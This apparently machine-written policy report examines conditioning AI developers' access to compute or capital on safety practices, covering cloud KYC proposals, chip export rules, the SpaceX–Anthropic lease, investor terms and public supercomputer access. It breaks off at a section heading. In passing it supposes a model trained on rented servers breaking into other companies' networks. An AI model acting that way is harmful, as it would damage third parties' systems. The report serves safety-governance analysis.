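# Making access to compute or capital conditional on AI safety practices: compliance and displaced priorities

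## What conditional access is and who can impose it

SpaceX rents AI chips to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, under a deal that lets SpaceX take the chips back if Anthropic's AI does harm. Anthropic could therefore lose computing power because of how its systems behave, whether or not that behavior is legal.

Conditional access terms make a developer's access to compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) or capital depend on how it handles safety. Anyone who designs or judges such a term has to ask whether the recipient changes its practice or only its reporting, and what it neglects in order to comply.

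In this report, a provider supplies compute or capital and sets the condition for access to it, like a cloud company that rents servers to AI developers. A recipient gets the compute or capital and has to meet the condition, like a start-up that trains a language model on those servers. A safety condition is a term that makes access, its price or its continuation depend on a safety or security practice. The recipient must meet an entry condition before it gets any access. For example, the cloud company switches on the servers only after the start-up shows it a plan for testing the model for dangerous capabilities. A continuing condition applies for as long as access lasts, so the start-up has to run those tests on every new version or lose the servers.

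In paper compliance, the recipient produces the required documents or structures without changing the practice they are meant to change. An example is the start-up writing the plan, appointing a head of testing and releasing models exactly as before. Substantive compliance changes the practice itself, as when the start-up holds back a model that failed a test and that it would otherwise have released. Displacement occurs when a condition takes money, staff time or attention away from other goals. If the start-up moves its two security engineers onto test reports for the cloud company, it has less staff time for protecting the model from theft. Displacement can come with either kind of compliance, so a recipient can meet a condition in full and still end up less safe overall.

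### Why compute and capital can carry a condition

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware, which few firms own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for AI work. Such clusters cost so much to build that many developers rent them. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, April 2024) put the combined share of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud at about two-thirds of a roughly $180 billion market for rented computing infrastructure. That figure is old and covers ordinary web hosting as well as AI, so it only roughly indicates how few firms can supply a frontier training run.

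Rented compute also comes with a meter. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations. The conversion is simple:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved

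By this formula, 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider can get the number of chips and the running time from its bill, and the full speed from the chip's specification. It has to estimate what percentage of full speed the chips ran at, but can get an upper bound by assuming 100 per cent.

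A cloud provider can also stop supplying a customer with computing power at any point. Egan and Heim contrast this with chip sales, where the seller cannot take a chip back after export or control what the buyer does with it. A continuing condition is therefore much easier to attach to rented compute than to sold hardware.

Conditional access is hardest to impose on a developer that owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, so that nobody escapes by calling the use internal. A law could achieve this, but private bargaining cannot, because a company has little reason to cut off its own model team at the request of outsiders.

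Conditions on capital can reach some developers that do not rent compute, since someone has to finance their data centres. But investors cannot meter how a developer uses their money, so funds meant for security can pay for advertising. They also cannot withdraw money the developer has already spent, so their leverage comes from what they have not yet paid out.

### Four roles for the cloud company

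The idea that cloud companies might use this position for safety goes back at least to Shevlane (2022), *Structured Access*, a chapter mostly about how developers should give users access to finished models. In an endnote, Shevlane suggests that a provider selling compute for a training run could check that the proposed model meets certain safety standards. The endnote doesn't specify the standards or how to check them, but it quotes an earlier proposal to extend cloud companies' existing identity checks and acceptable-use policies to cover the misuse of AI.

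Heim and colleagues base their proposal on regulatory intermediaries, private firms that do part of a regulator's work. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people, and banks do much the same for financial transactions. The proposal would give compute providers four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects the customer's models and data with guards, firewalls and up-to-date hardware. Heim and colleagues judged that these defences, together with decent security by the customer, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but would not stop well-resourced and persistent experts. As a record keeper, the provider stores information on who its customers are and how much compute they use, most of which it already holds for billing. As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it. For example, a developer might declare that it is training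 several small models, which would escape a reporting duty that applies to one large model. The provider would compare this declaration with the actual pattern of use and flag a mismatch.

The enforcer acts on violations. As an entry condition, it can refuse a developer a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Later, it can slow a workload, reduce the developer's allotment, impose a fine or close the account. It may act on a regulator's decision or on a breach of the provider's own terms of service, which Heim and colleagues suggest providers could expand to include AI safety requirements.

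According to the paper, record keeping and closing accounts were highly feasible in 2024, and providers already did both. Recognising a very large training run and counting its operations also seemed likely to work. But without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not establish which data went into a model or whether the customer had run a particular safety evaluation. "Confidential computing", which would let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, needed more research.

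That gap matters because most safety conditions concern testing, safeguards or internal decisions, and very few concern the number of operations. A cloud company can cut off a developer's access, but its usage data won't show whether the developer has skipped a test. It needs another source of information for that, and closer monitoring raises privacy objections. Heim and colleagues call their scheme a conceptual model, not a finished policy blueprint. They argue that providers could play these roles, which leaves open whether developers would behave more safely if providers did so.

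### The know-your-customer proposal and what became of it

A provider can hardly enforce conditions on a customer it hasn't identified. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim proposed borrowing the "know your customer" rules of banking, which require a bank to establish who a client is before serving them.

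Under Egan and Heim's plan, the US government would set a threshold in total computing operations, high enough to exempt everyone outside frontier development, and would revise it as training became more efficient. Providers above the threshold would gather information on customers, look for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would build up the staff and expertise to run the scheme, and the government would press other countries to adopt the same standards. The immediate aim was to close a gap in export controls, since Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them. Egan and Heim also saw the scheme as groundwork for domestic safety rules.

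For a while American policy moved in the direction they wanted. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department published a draft rule in January 2024. As Allison and Triolo describe it, providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and beneficial owners. For large training runs they would also have reported the expected compute, the dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices and past breaches. The government could then have ordered a provider to close an account. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to depend on customers for the more sensitive facts, such as how they tested their models for dangerous behaviour. Relying on customers' own accounts in this way encourages them to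 comply only on paper.

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts. The draft rule was also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not automatically end it. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents that relies on a copy from March 2025, still described the rule as neither enacted nor finalised. The order on AI that Trump signed in June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models.

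Customer checks returned in a different form on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export-control measure of chip speed, added up across linked sites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

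So only the nationality part of the proposal is in force. This check does not depend on testing, so a British developer that never tests its models passes, while a Chinese developer with exemplary testing needs a licence. Neither the November rule nor the June order makes an American developer's access to compute depend on how it tests or secures its models, which leaves such safety conditions largely to providers that choose to set them.

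### Who can withhold what

Cloud companies have attracted most of the attention, but several other kinds of provider can also set conditions on access. Providers differ in what they can withhold and what they have already supplied.

| Provider | What it can withhold | What is already out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Rented capacity, in whole or in part, as the contract allows | Models that the recipient has trained and copied elsewhere |
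| Chip seller | Chips it has not yet delivered | Chips in the recipient's data centre |
| Investor | The next funding round or instalment | Money it has paid in |
| Lender | Credit that the recipient has not yet drawn | Money that the recipient has drawn and spent |
| Insurer | Cover, renewal or a lower premium | Cover it has sold, until the policy runs out |
| Government | Public compute, grants, contracts and export licences | Grants already spent and chips already exported |

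Contracts can shift these boundaries. A loan agreement may let the lender demand early repayment after a breach, although that right is worth little if the recipient has no cash. Of the six, the chip seller has the most uneven power, with a great deal before delivery and little afterwards unless the recipient wants more chips. Egan and Heim mention a proposal to use this power before delivery by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, who wanted the United States to reserve its most advanced chips for buyers that agreed to minimum AI standards.

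### Conditions a provider chooses and conditions it passes on

Some providers set conditions by choice, and others because the law requires them to. SpaceX's right to take back its chips is a condition set by choice. So is a demand that Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, made of data-centre operators in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, the operators had to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. This demand has nothing to do with safety testing, but it shows that a chip seller can try to restrict whom the recipients of its chips serve.

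The November 2026 rule is an example of the other mechanism. A chip supplier must ask a foreign data centre whether its customers come from the restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even when the sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a licence becomes necessary if the buyer later provides compute above the threshold to such customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier then cannot safely ship without a licence. The data centre therefore has to disclose information about its customers to get chips, even though it has no contract with the government.

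The difference between a provider's own term and a legal duty matters to designers because it determines who can waive the condition. A provider can drop its own term for a customer that is valuable enough, and the customer can look for a rival that doesn't require it. A provider cannot waive a legal duty, which also binds every other provider within the law's reach.

Legal conditions are also vulnerable, because governments change and courts may reject them. Executive Order 14110 lasted about fifteen months. The November rule may face a challenge too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority.

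## Safety terms in private compute and investment deals

Private contracts with AI developers specify prices, delivery dates and notice periods in detail, but safety terms are much harder to find. For example, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in a social media post that SpaceX had the right to take its chips back from Anthropic, but that right may not be in the contract.

### The SpaceX and Anthropic deal

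On 6 May 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. They did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Both had commercial reasons to sign. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had more chips at Colossus 1 than its own AI model, Grok, could use.

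Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as writing that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". Musk added that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The only check he described on whether a company qualified was his own. He had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, asking how they made sure that Claude was good for humanity, and came away impressed. He named no test or standard that Anthropic had to meet, so another developer could not learn from his account how to qualify.

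The press release did not mention the right to reclaim, and *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) says it is unclear whether the contract contains it. SpaceX chose not to file the agreements with its share prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, asked SpaceX about this, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings. SpaceX replied on 1 June that the agreements were ordinary business and that it did not depend on them, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the capacity. The evidence for the harm clause is therefore Musk's word, while the exit terms appear in both companies' filings, for which the companies are accountable to regulators and investors.

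If the clause exists, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and Willison presumes that would be Musk. Few people at SpaceX could overrule him. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he will control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of the board. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the provision mattered less than the person running it.

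Musk has used similar words loosely before. In February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men. SpaceX could withdraw a data centre over a chatbot's answers if the clause is read that broadly, but might have to wait for a catastrophe if it is read narrowly. The clause also covers only results and names no safety practices, so Anthropic cannot tell from it whether more testing or better security would protect its supply of compute.

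The exit terms have changed since May. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), SpaceX first disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. A week later Musk posted that SpaceX had agreed only to a 180-day lease, but Reuters pointed out that the filing did not mention one. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles the two accounts by adding those three months to the 90 days' notice, which makes roughly 180 days.

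Between May and October the companies enlarged the deal and delayed the earliest date it can end. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in total by sometime in 2029. The earliest date for giving notice has moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The agreements could therefore end between early April and the end of June 2027 at the earliest, depending on the exact notice dates. Anthropic kept these terms when it amended its filing on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

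A harm clause would matter most during the fixed periods, when it might be SpaceX's only way to take the chips back unless Anthropic broke the contract in some other respect. After those periods, SpaceX can leave for any reason with 90 days' notice, and it told the SEC that doing so would have no adverse contractual consequences. It would then need a harm clause only to act faster. The amendments lengthened the fixed periods, which makes it more important whether the clause exists.

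A right to leave without giving reasons is an imprecise way to enforce safety. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic could not be sure whether it did so over safety or because it wanted the chips, and Musk has mentioned both possibilities. In late May he wrote that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very tight. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X in November, the contract would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied, Infobae reports, that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Reportedly, neither side has given notice.

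### What Anthropic owes its other suppliers

Anthropic filed publicly for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Reuters had already seen a confidential draft, and its report appears in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. In the draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade with six partners. About 80 per cent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

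| Supplier | Expected spending in the September draft | Reported way out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Default by either party |
| Google | $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | Material breach by Amazon; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion, later raised to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice after the fixed periods |
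| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Material breach that Microsoft fails to correct |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft commitments total $413.7 billion and account for the 80 per cent. That share may no longer hold, because Anthropic's commitments had reached about $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put $213.8 billion of commitments in a separate category on 2 November because they depended on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or someone had the right to terminate them.

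The Google and Amazon agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. They affect both sides' leverage and may also affect Anthropic's own safety decisions. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The contracts make caution more expensive, because if Anthropic held back a model that had failed a safety test, it could lose revenue and still owe the same minimum payments.

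The reported exit terms in the Amazon and Microsoft contracts protect the customer by letting Anthropic leave if its supplier commits a serious breach. Reuters, Infobae and Cape Fear Advisors, in their accounts of the filing, mention no right for a provider to suspend service because Anthropic's models are unsafe or it has broken an acceptable-use policy. The contracts may still contain one, because a company summarising a long agreement for investors leaves out most of its clauses. Anthropic does warn investors in general terms that suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate its compute. Until the contracts are published, anyone designing safety conditions for compute deals has no clause to copy from these two.

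Amazon's financing of Anthropic comes closer to a usable model. According to Mint, Amazon has agreed to lend or invest up to $15 billion more in tranches of $5 billion, releasing each one only when Anthropic reaches specified milestones in computing capacity. These milestones reward Anthropic for growing. A provider of money or compute could use the same structure with safety milestones, although safe practice is harder to check than capacity.

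Amazon has no comparable influence inside Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion, but its stake may not exceed 12 per cent, its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect most of the directors, although the AI blogger Zvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

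Anthropic describes this structure as consistent with its commitment to safety, and the structure may protect the company from investors who want faster releases. It also stops an investor from demanding more caution through the board. To impose a safety condition, Amazon would have to write it into a contract or attach it to money it has not yet paid.

### What cloud terms of use cover

Large cloud companies publish acceptable-use policies that apply to their ordinary customers. Amazon Web Services bans using its services for illegal or fraudulent activity, encouraging violence or terrorism, promoting child sexual exploitation, attacking other computer systems or sending spam. Google Cloud's list is similar. Microsoft's standard terms also exclude uses in which a service failure could lead to death, serious injury or severe environmental damage. All three reserve the right to suspend customers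 who break the rules, and Microsoft relied on its terms of service when it cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025.

These policies govern what a customer does with the service, but they barely cover how a developer tests or secures a model that it trains there. A start-up could rent thousands of chips, train a powerful model, skip every test for dangerous capabilities and store the model with poor security without breaking the rules. If the model later broke into another company's network from the rented servers, the ban on attacks would apply only after the harm had happened. But the policies describe the forbidden conduct, so a customer can tell what is prohibited more easily than Anthropic can under Musk's phrase about harming humanity.

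Microsoft goes further in the code of conduct for its enterprise AI services. Customers who build applications on the AI models it hosts must test those applications, provide human oversight and limit harmful inputs and outputs, or risk losing access. But the code covers companies that build on a finished model, such as the maker of a medical chatbot. It doesn't cover developers that rent chips to train new models, which is where the more dangerous capabilities first appear. The largest developers also negotiate their own contracts, so for them the published terms may be only a starting point.

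### The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

Microsoft has financed OpenAI and supplied it with computing power since 2019. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. Unlike an acceptable-use policy, the board dealt directly with how a company decides a model is ready for the public, which is a safety practice.

In a June 2024 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed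 in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

The company that skipped the review was therefore the one supplying the chips and the money, although discussions of conditional access usually assume that the provider is careful and the recipient needs watching. A condition that bound only OpenAI would not have covered this test, because Microsoft ran it in its own product. OpenAI could hardly have threatened to cut Microsoft off, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power. The public learned of the episode only because a former employee spoke to a journalist more than a year later. A joint board can have real authority over releases and still have no way of learning that one of its members has released something.

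### Promises and warranties in venture capital

Investors in smaller AI companies have tried voluntary promises. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, an American non-profit, published commitments on responsible AI, and dozens of venture capital firms signed up. A start-up that adopts the commitments promises to secure its leadership's support for responsible AI, be open about its systems, forecast their risks and benefits, test them for safety and keep improving them.

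The investors promised less. They agreed to make reasonable efforts to encourage their companies to adopt the commitments, and to consult the commitments when considering an investment. An investor could keep that promise by raising the subject at one meeting and then funding a company that refused. Responsible Innovation Labs attached no penalty to breaking the commitments and set up no public audit of the signatories, so nobody can tell from the list of signatories whether any start-up tested its products more carefully as a result. The commitments are also not safety conditions in the strict sense, because no investment depends on them.

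Binding language on AI has also reached venture capital, through the model documents that lawyers often use to draft investments. Trade bodies publish these documents, including the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) in the United States and the British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association (BVCA). Both associations address AI through warranties, which are statements of fact that the company makes to the investor when they sign. If a warranty turns out to be false, the investor can claim compensation.

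In the NVCA's model share purchase agreement, the company can warrant that it uses generative AI tools lawfully and within their licences, does not expose confidential information to them, and has not used them in ways that would weaken its ownership of its inventions and software. These statements protect the value of what the investor is buying. They do not cover whether the company has tested its own models for dangerous capabilities or could prevent the models from being stolen, so a developer with no safety programme could sign them truthfully.

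A warranty also covers only the facts on the day the company gives it. An investor who cares about later conduct needs a promise that still binds the company after it receives the money. The NVCA's template investors' rights agreement already offers an optional promise about cybersecurity, and a duty to test each new AI model could be added. Responding to a breach is harder, because an investor that sues a company it partly owns reduces the value of its own shares. Amazon can instead withhold an unpaid tranche, which makes tranches a better pattern for a safety condition than the warranties.

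### When the provider is also a rival

Many of the companies best placed to impose safety conditions compete with the developers they supply. SpaceX trains Grok in Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' cloud businesses. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic also warned that these providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate compute.

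If a provider competes with its customer, a loosely worded safety term would give it a respectable excuse to cut the customer off just before an important release. A right to inspect the customer's safety tests could harm the customer even if the provider never used it to cut them off, because the tests would show what the customer's next model can do.

But the conflict of interest can also make a provider too lenient. SpaceX earned 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue in 2026 from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Amazon would put a $110 billion contract and the value of its own shares at risk if it stopped serving Anthropic. Whether a provider is too lenient or too strict probably depends on the market for chips. Regardless of how dangerous the customer's AI is, a provider has a reason to overlook a breach when its data centres are idle, and to find one when it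 is short of capacity for its own models.

Musk's own answer is to compare the deal to SpaceX's rocket business, which launches competitors' satellites at fair prices. The comparison has some force, since a supplier that mistreats one competitor will find it harder to sign the next. But a satellite operator needs the rocket only until its satellite reaches orbit, while a compute customer needs the data centre every day. There are also no reports of SpaceX making its launches conditional on a test of benefit to humanity.

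A better reply is to have the contract refer to a safety standard written by an outside body and let an independent arbiter, rather than the provider, decide whether the recipient has broken it. The provider would then act on the arbiter's finding, much as Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies act on a regulator's decision. Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, have agreed to something similar on a different question. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, a finding that was to affect payments between them.

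Independent evaluators could also supply the evidence. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access to its internal tools and systems for an independent evaluation, although specified confidential information can be withheld from publication. A compute contract could make continued access to compute depend on such an evaluation. No published account of Anthropic's contracts describes such a condition.

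An arbiter offers little protection, however, if the provider can also leave without giving a reason. Even if an arbiter cleared Anthropic, SpaceX could accept the ruling and still give 90 days' notice. To make the protection effective, SpaceX would have to give up that right for a fixed period or limit it to grounds the arbiter had confirmed. SpaceX told the SEC that it had negotiated for the flexibility to leave, so it would presumably want a higher price for giving it up. Anthropic's longer contracts with Amazon (until 2036) and Microsoft (until 2033) seem to leave the providers few ways out. A safety exit with an outside arbiter would give them a new one, but Anthropic would have to agree to add it before the contracts end.

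## Safety terms attached to public compute, chip exports and official approvals

Governments publish many of the conditions they set, so outsiders can count the safety clauses in them, which is not possible with Anthropic's contracts. The main published terms for public supercomputers in Britain and the United States do not require any specific AI safety practice, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Export rules for chips are much stricter, but they mostly address theft and diversion. Some of the strongest safety terms come from the attorneys general of two American states, whose consent OpenAI needed for a financial restructuring.

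### What users of Isambard-AI agree to

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computer, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), through which the government awards computing time to researchers and companies. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country.

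Users must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* on behalf of their institution before they can log in. The eligibility clauses limit access to approved projects, normally those with a grant from the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and ban commercial use. The security clauses require users to protect their accounts, report security breaches, and send and receive data only from approved locations. The clauses on lawful use cover fraud, terrorism, data protection, export controls and modern slavery, among many other subjects.

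Two clauses mention AI directly. One requires users to comply, where relevant, with the EU AI Act and any British laws and guidance on AI. The other requires them to run any AI in line with government guidance, regulations and law, and refers them for details to the Office for AI, which the government has since merged into a department. Neither clause specifies a test, a safeguard or a limit on what users may build.

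The reference to the EU AI Act might seem to bring in safety duties indirectly. The Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and secure them against theft. But it exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which is most of what Isambard-AI is for. It also presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group only above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. The largest award in the 2026 open call was 1.4 million chip-hours, equivalent to the whole machine for about 11 days. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of full speed, that gives:

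1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

So even the largest project could reach only about a fifth of the threshold by training a model from scratch. A project could still be harmful, because a user could strip the safeguards from an existing open model with far less compute. The EU's AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres for AI start-ups and researchers, are in a similar position. The Act applies to their users whether or not an access contract repeats it.

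*Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the terms on which the University of Bristol received public money for the machine, requires the university and its funder to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and obtain any necessary approval before the work begins. It defines the Project as buying, installing and running the computer, and expressly excludes the research that users carry out on it. The ethics requirement therefore covers the data centre but not the models that people train there.

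According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI Project Description*, the funding for Isambard-AI supports research that informs efforts to reduce risks from frontier AI, "particularly AI safety", as well as research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies more generally. Users must make every reasonable effort to use their results in line with this description, but a medical researcher can easily do so without ever running a safety test.

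The university already has a better template for a safety condition in its rules on extremist material. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, researchers who want to store such material for legitimate work need written permission from a research ethics committee. They must then notify the university's information security team, its Secretary's Office and the centre's director. The rule specifies a hazardous activity and who must approve it in advance. The university could apply the same procedure to experiments that train a model to attack computer networks or help design a pathogen.

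### Checks and penalties on Isambard-AI

The access terms let the university demand information about users' software, data and results to verify compliance, and share project details with UKRI or the government. If the university or UKRI believes a user is breaking the terms, the university can suspend access while it discusses the matter with the project's leader. Under the centre's policy, users should expect suspension while the centre investigates a serious breach, and the centre may report lawbreaking to the police.

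The university can also close an account if someone's use "poses a security risk to the System or any third party". This would probably cover an AI agent that began attacking other companies' networks from Isambard-AI. Like the ban on attacks in commercial cloud policies, it does little about an untested model until the model is visibly dangerous. The university could easily add a requirement to test models, since it already has the right to ask for evidence and the power to withdraw access.

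Some existing terms would be hard to enforce as written. AIRR's Rapid Access route helps small companies develop AI products before launch, but the standard Isambard-AI terms prohibit "any commercial use". Unless a company's offer letter changes that term, strictly enforcing it would exclude many of the companies the route is meant to serve.

### How governments choose who gets public compute

The application stage is the natural place to set a condition for access, because the government can refuse compute before anyone has used it. The *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours per project. One of its four scoring criteria was "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", including how the applicant would manage them.

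This is the nearest thing to a safety condition in the British calls. Other applicants scored the proposals, each reviewing up to five from a separate pool. The main weakness is that the guidance describes no later check on whether the winners managed the risks as they had promised, so an applicant could earn a good score with a well-written paragraph and then ignore it. The government reserved the right to pause projects, but the stated reasons were high-priority work and urgent national needs.

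Smaller awards get a lighter review. Under UKRI's guidance for awards of up to 10,000 chip-hours, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff assesses the project's novelty, expected outputs and fit with government priorities. Applicants also go through due diligence under the "trusted research" principles, which concern secure collaboration with partners at home and abroad. On another UKRI route, assessors consider whether anyone has raised concerns about a project's compliance information. None of these checks requires a developer to test its models.

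The *Cloud access call* of July 2026 offered about 20 small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. Users must follow the service's operating procedures, and breaking them can lead to civil and criminal liability, "up to and including imprisonment". The government gives details of the security requirements only to successful applicants. Assessors also scored whether each project was ready to go ahead, based partly on whether the team could deliver it "safely", a word the guidance does not define.

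Start-ups that the government considers strategically important could get up to 1 million chip-hours each through Sovereign AI, a separate government scheme. They go through due diligence and must obey all applicable laws. The scheme specifically names copyright law, although a start-up with that much compute could do more harm by building a dangerous model than by infringing copyright.

The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list six criteria for research proposals:

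- fit with the programme's focus areas
- readiness to start
- technical feasibility
- need for the resources
- the team's experience
- a justified estimate of the compute required

The research topics NAIRR wants to support include security, trust and the interpretability of AI models. Teams can therefore win compute to study safety, but NAIRR doesn't require teams working on other topics to follow safety practices. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and recipients must report on their progress and make their results openly available.

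The sanctions on NAIRR users depend partly on who supplies the compute. ACCESS, another NSF programme, allocates some of the same machines, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the organisations that run the machines to suspend or terminate a user's access. A common safety term could be easier to introduce now that NAIRR has a central office. Bruch (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, that the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new NAIRR Operations Center. NSF says the new center will coordinate the suppliers and run the national application portal.

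| Terms | Eligibility | Security | Lawful use | AI safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI access terms | Approved project, no commercial use | Protected accounts, approved data locations | Criminal, data, export and AI law | None |
| AIRR open access call | UK-based applicant, priority research area | Trusted-research information | Subsidy law | One scored question on responsible research, with no required practice |
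| AIRR cloud call | Small or medium-sized UK business | Operating procedures | Subsidy law | None, apart from an undefined reference to safe delivery |
| NAIRR Pilot | Organisation based in the US, project involving AI | Citizenship limits at a few facilities | Applicants disclose legal restrictions on code and data | None |

Not every user of public compute needs a safety condition. A student classifying medical images poses little risk, and elaborate testing requirements would take time from the research. The lack of such conditions matters for the few projects that build or modify powerful general-purpose models, which the government could identify by asking applicants what they intend to train.

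### A research grant with stronger machinery

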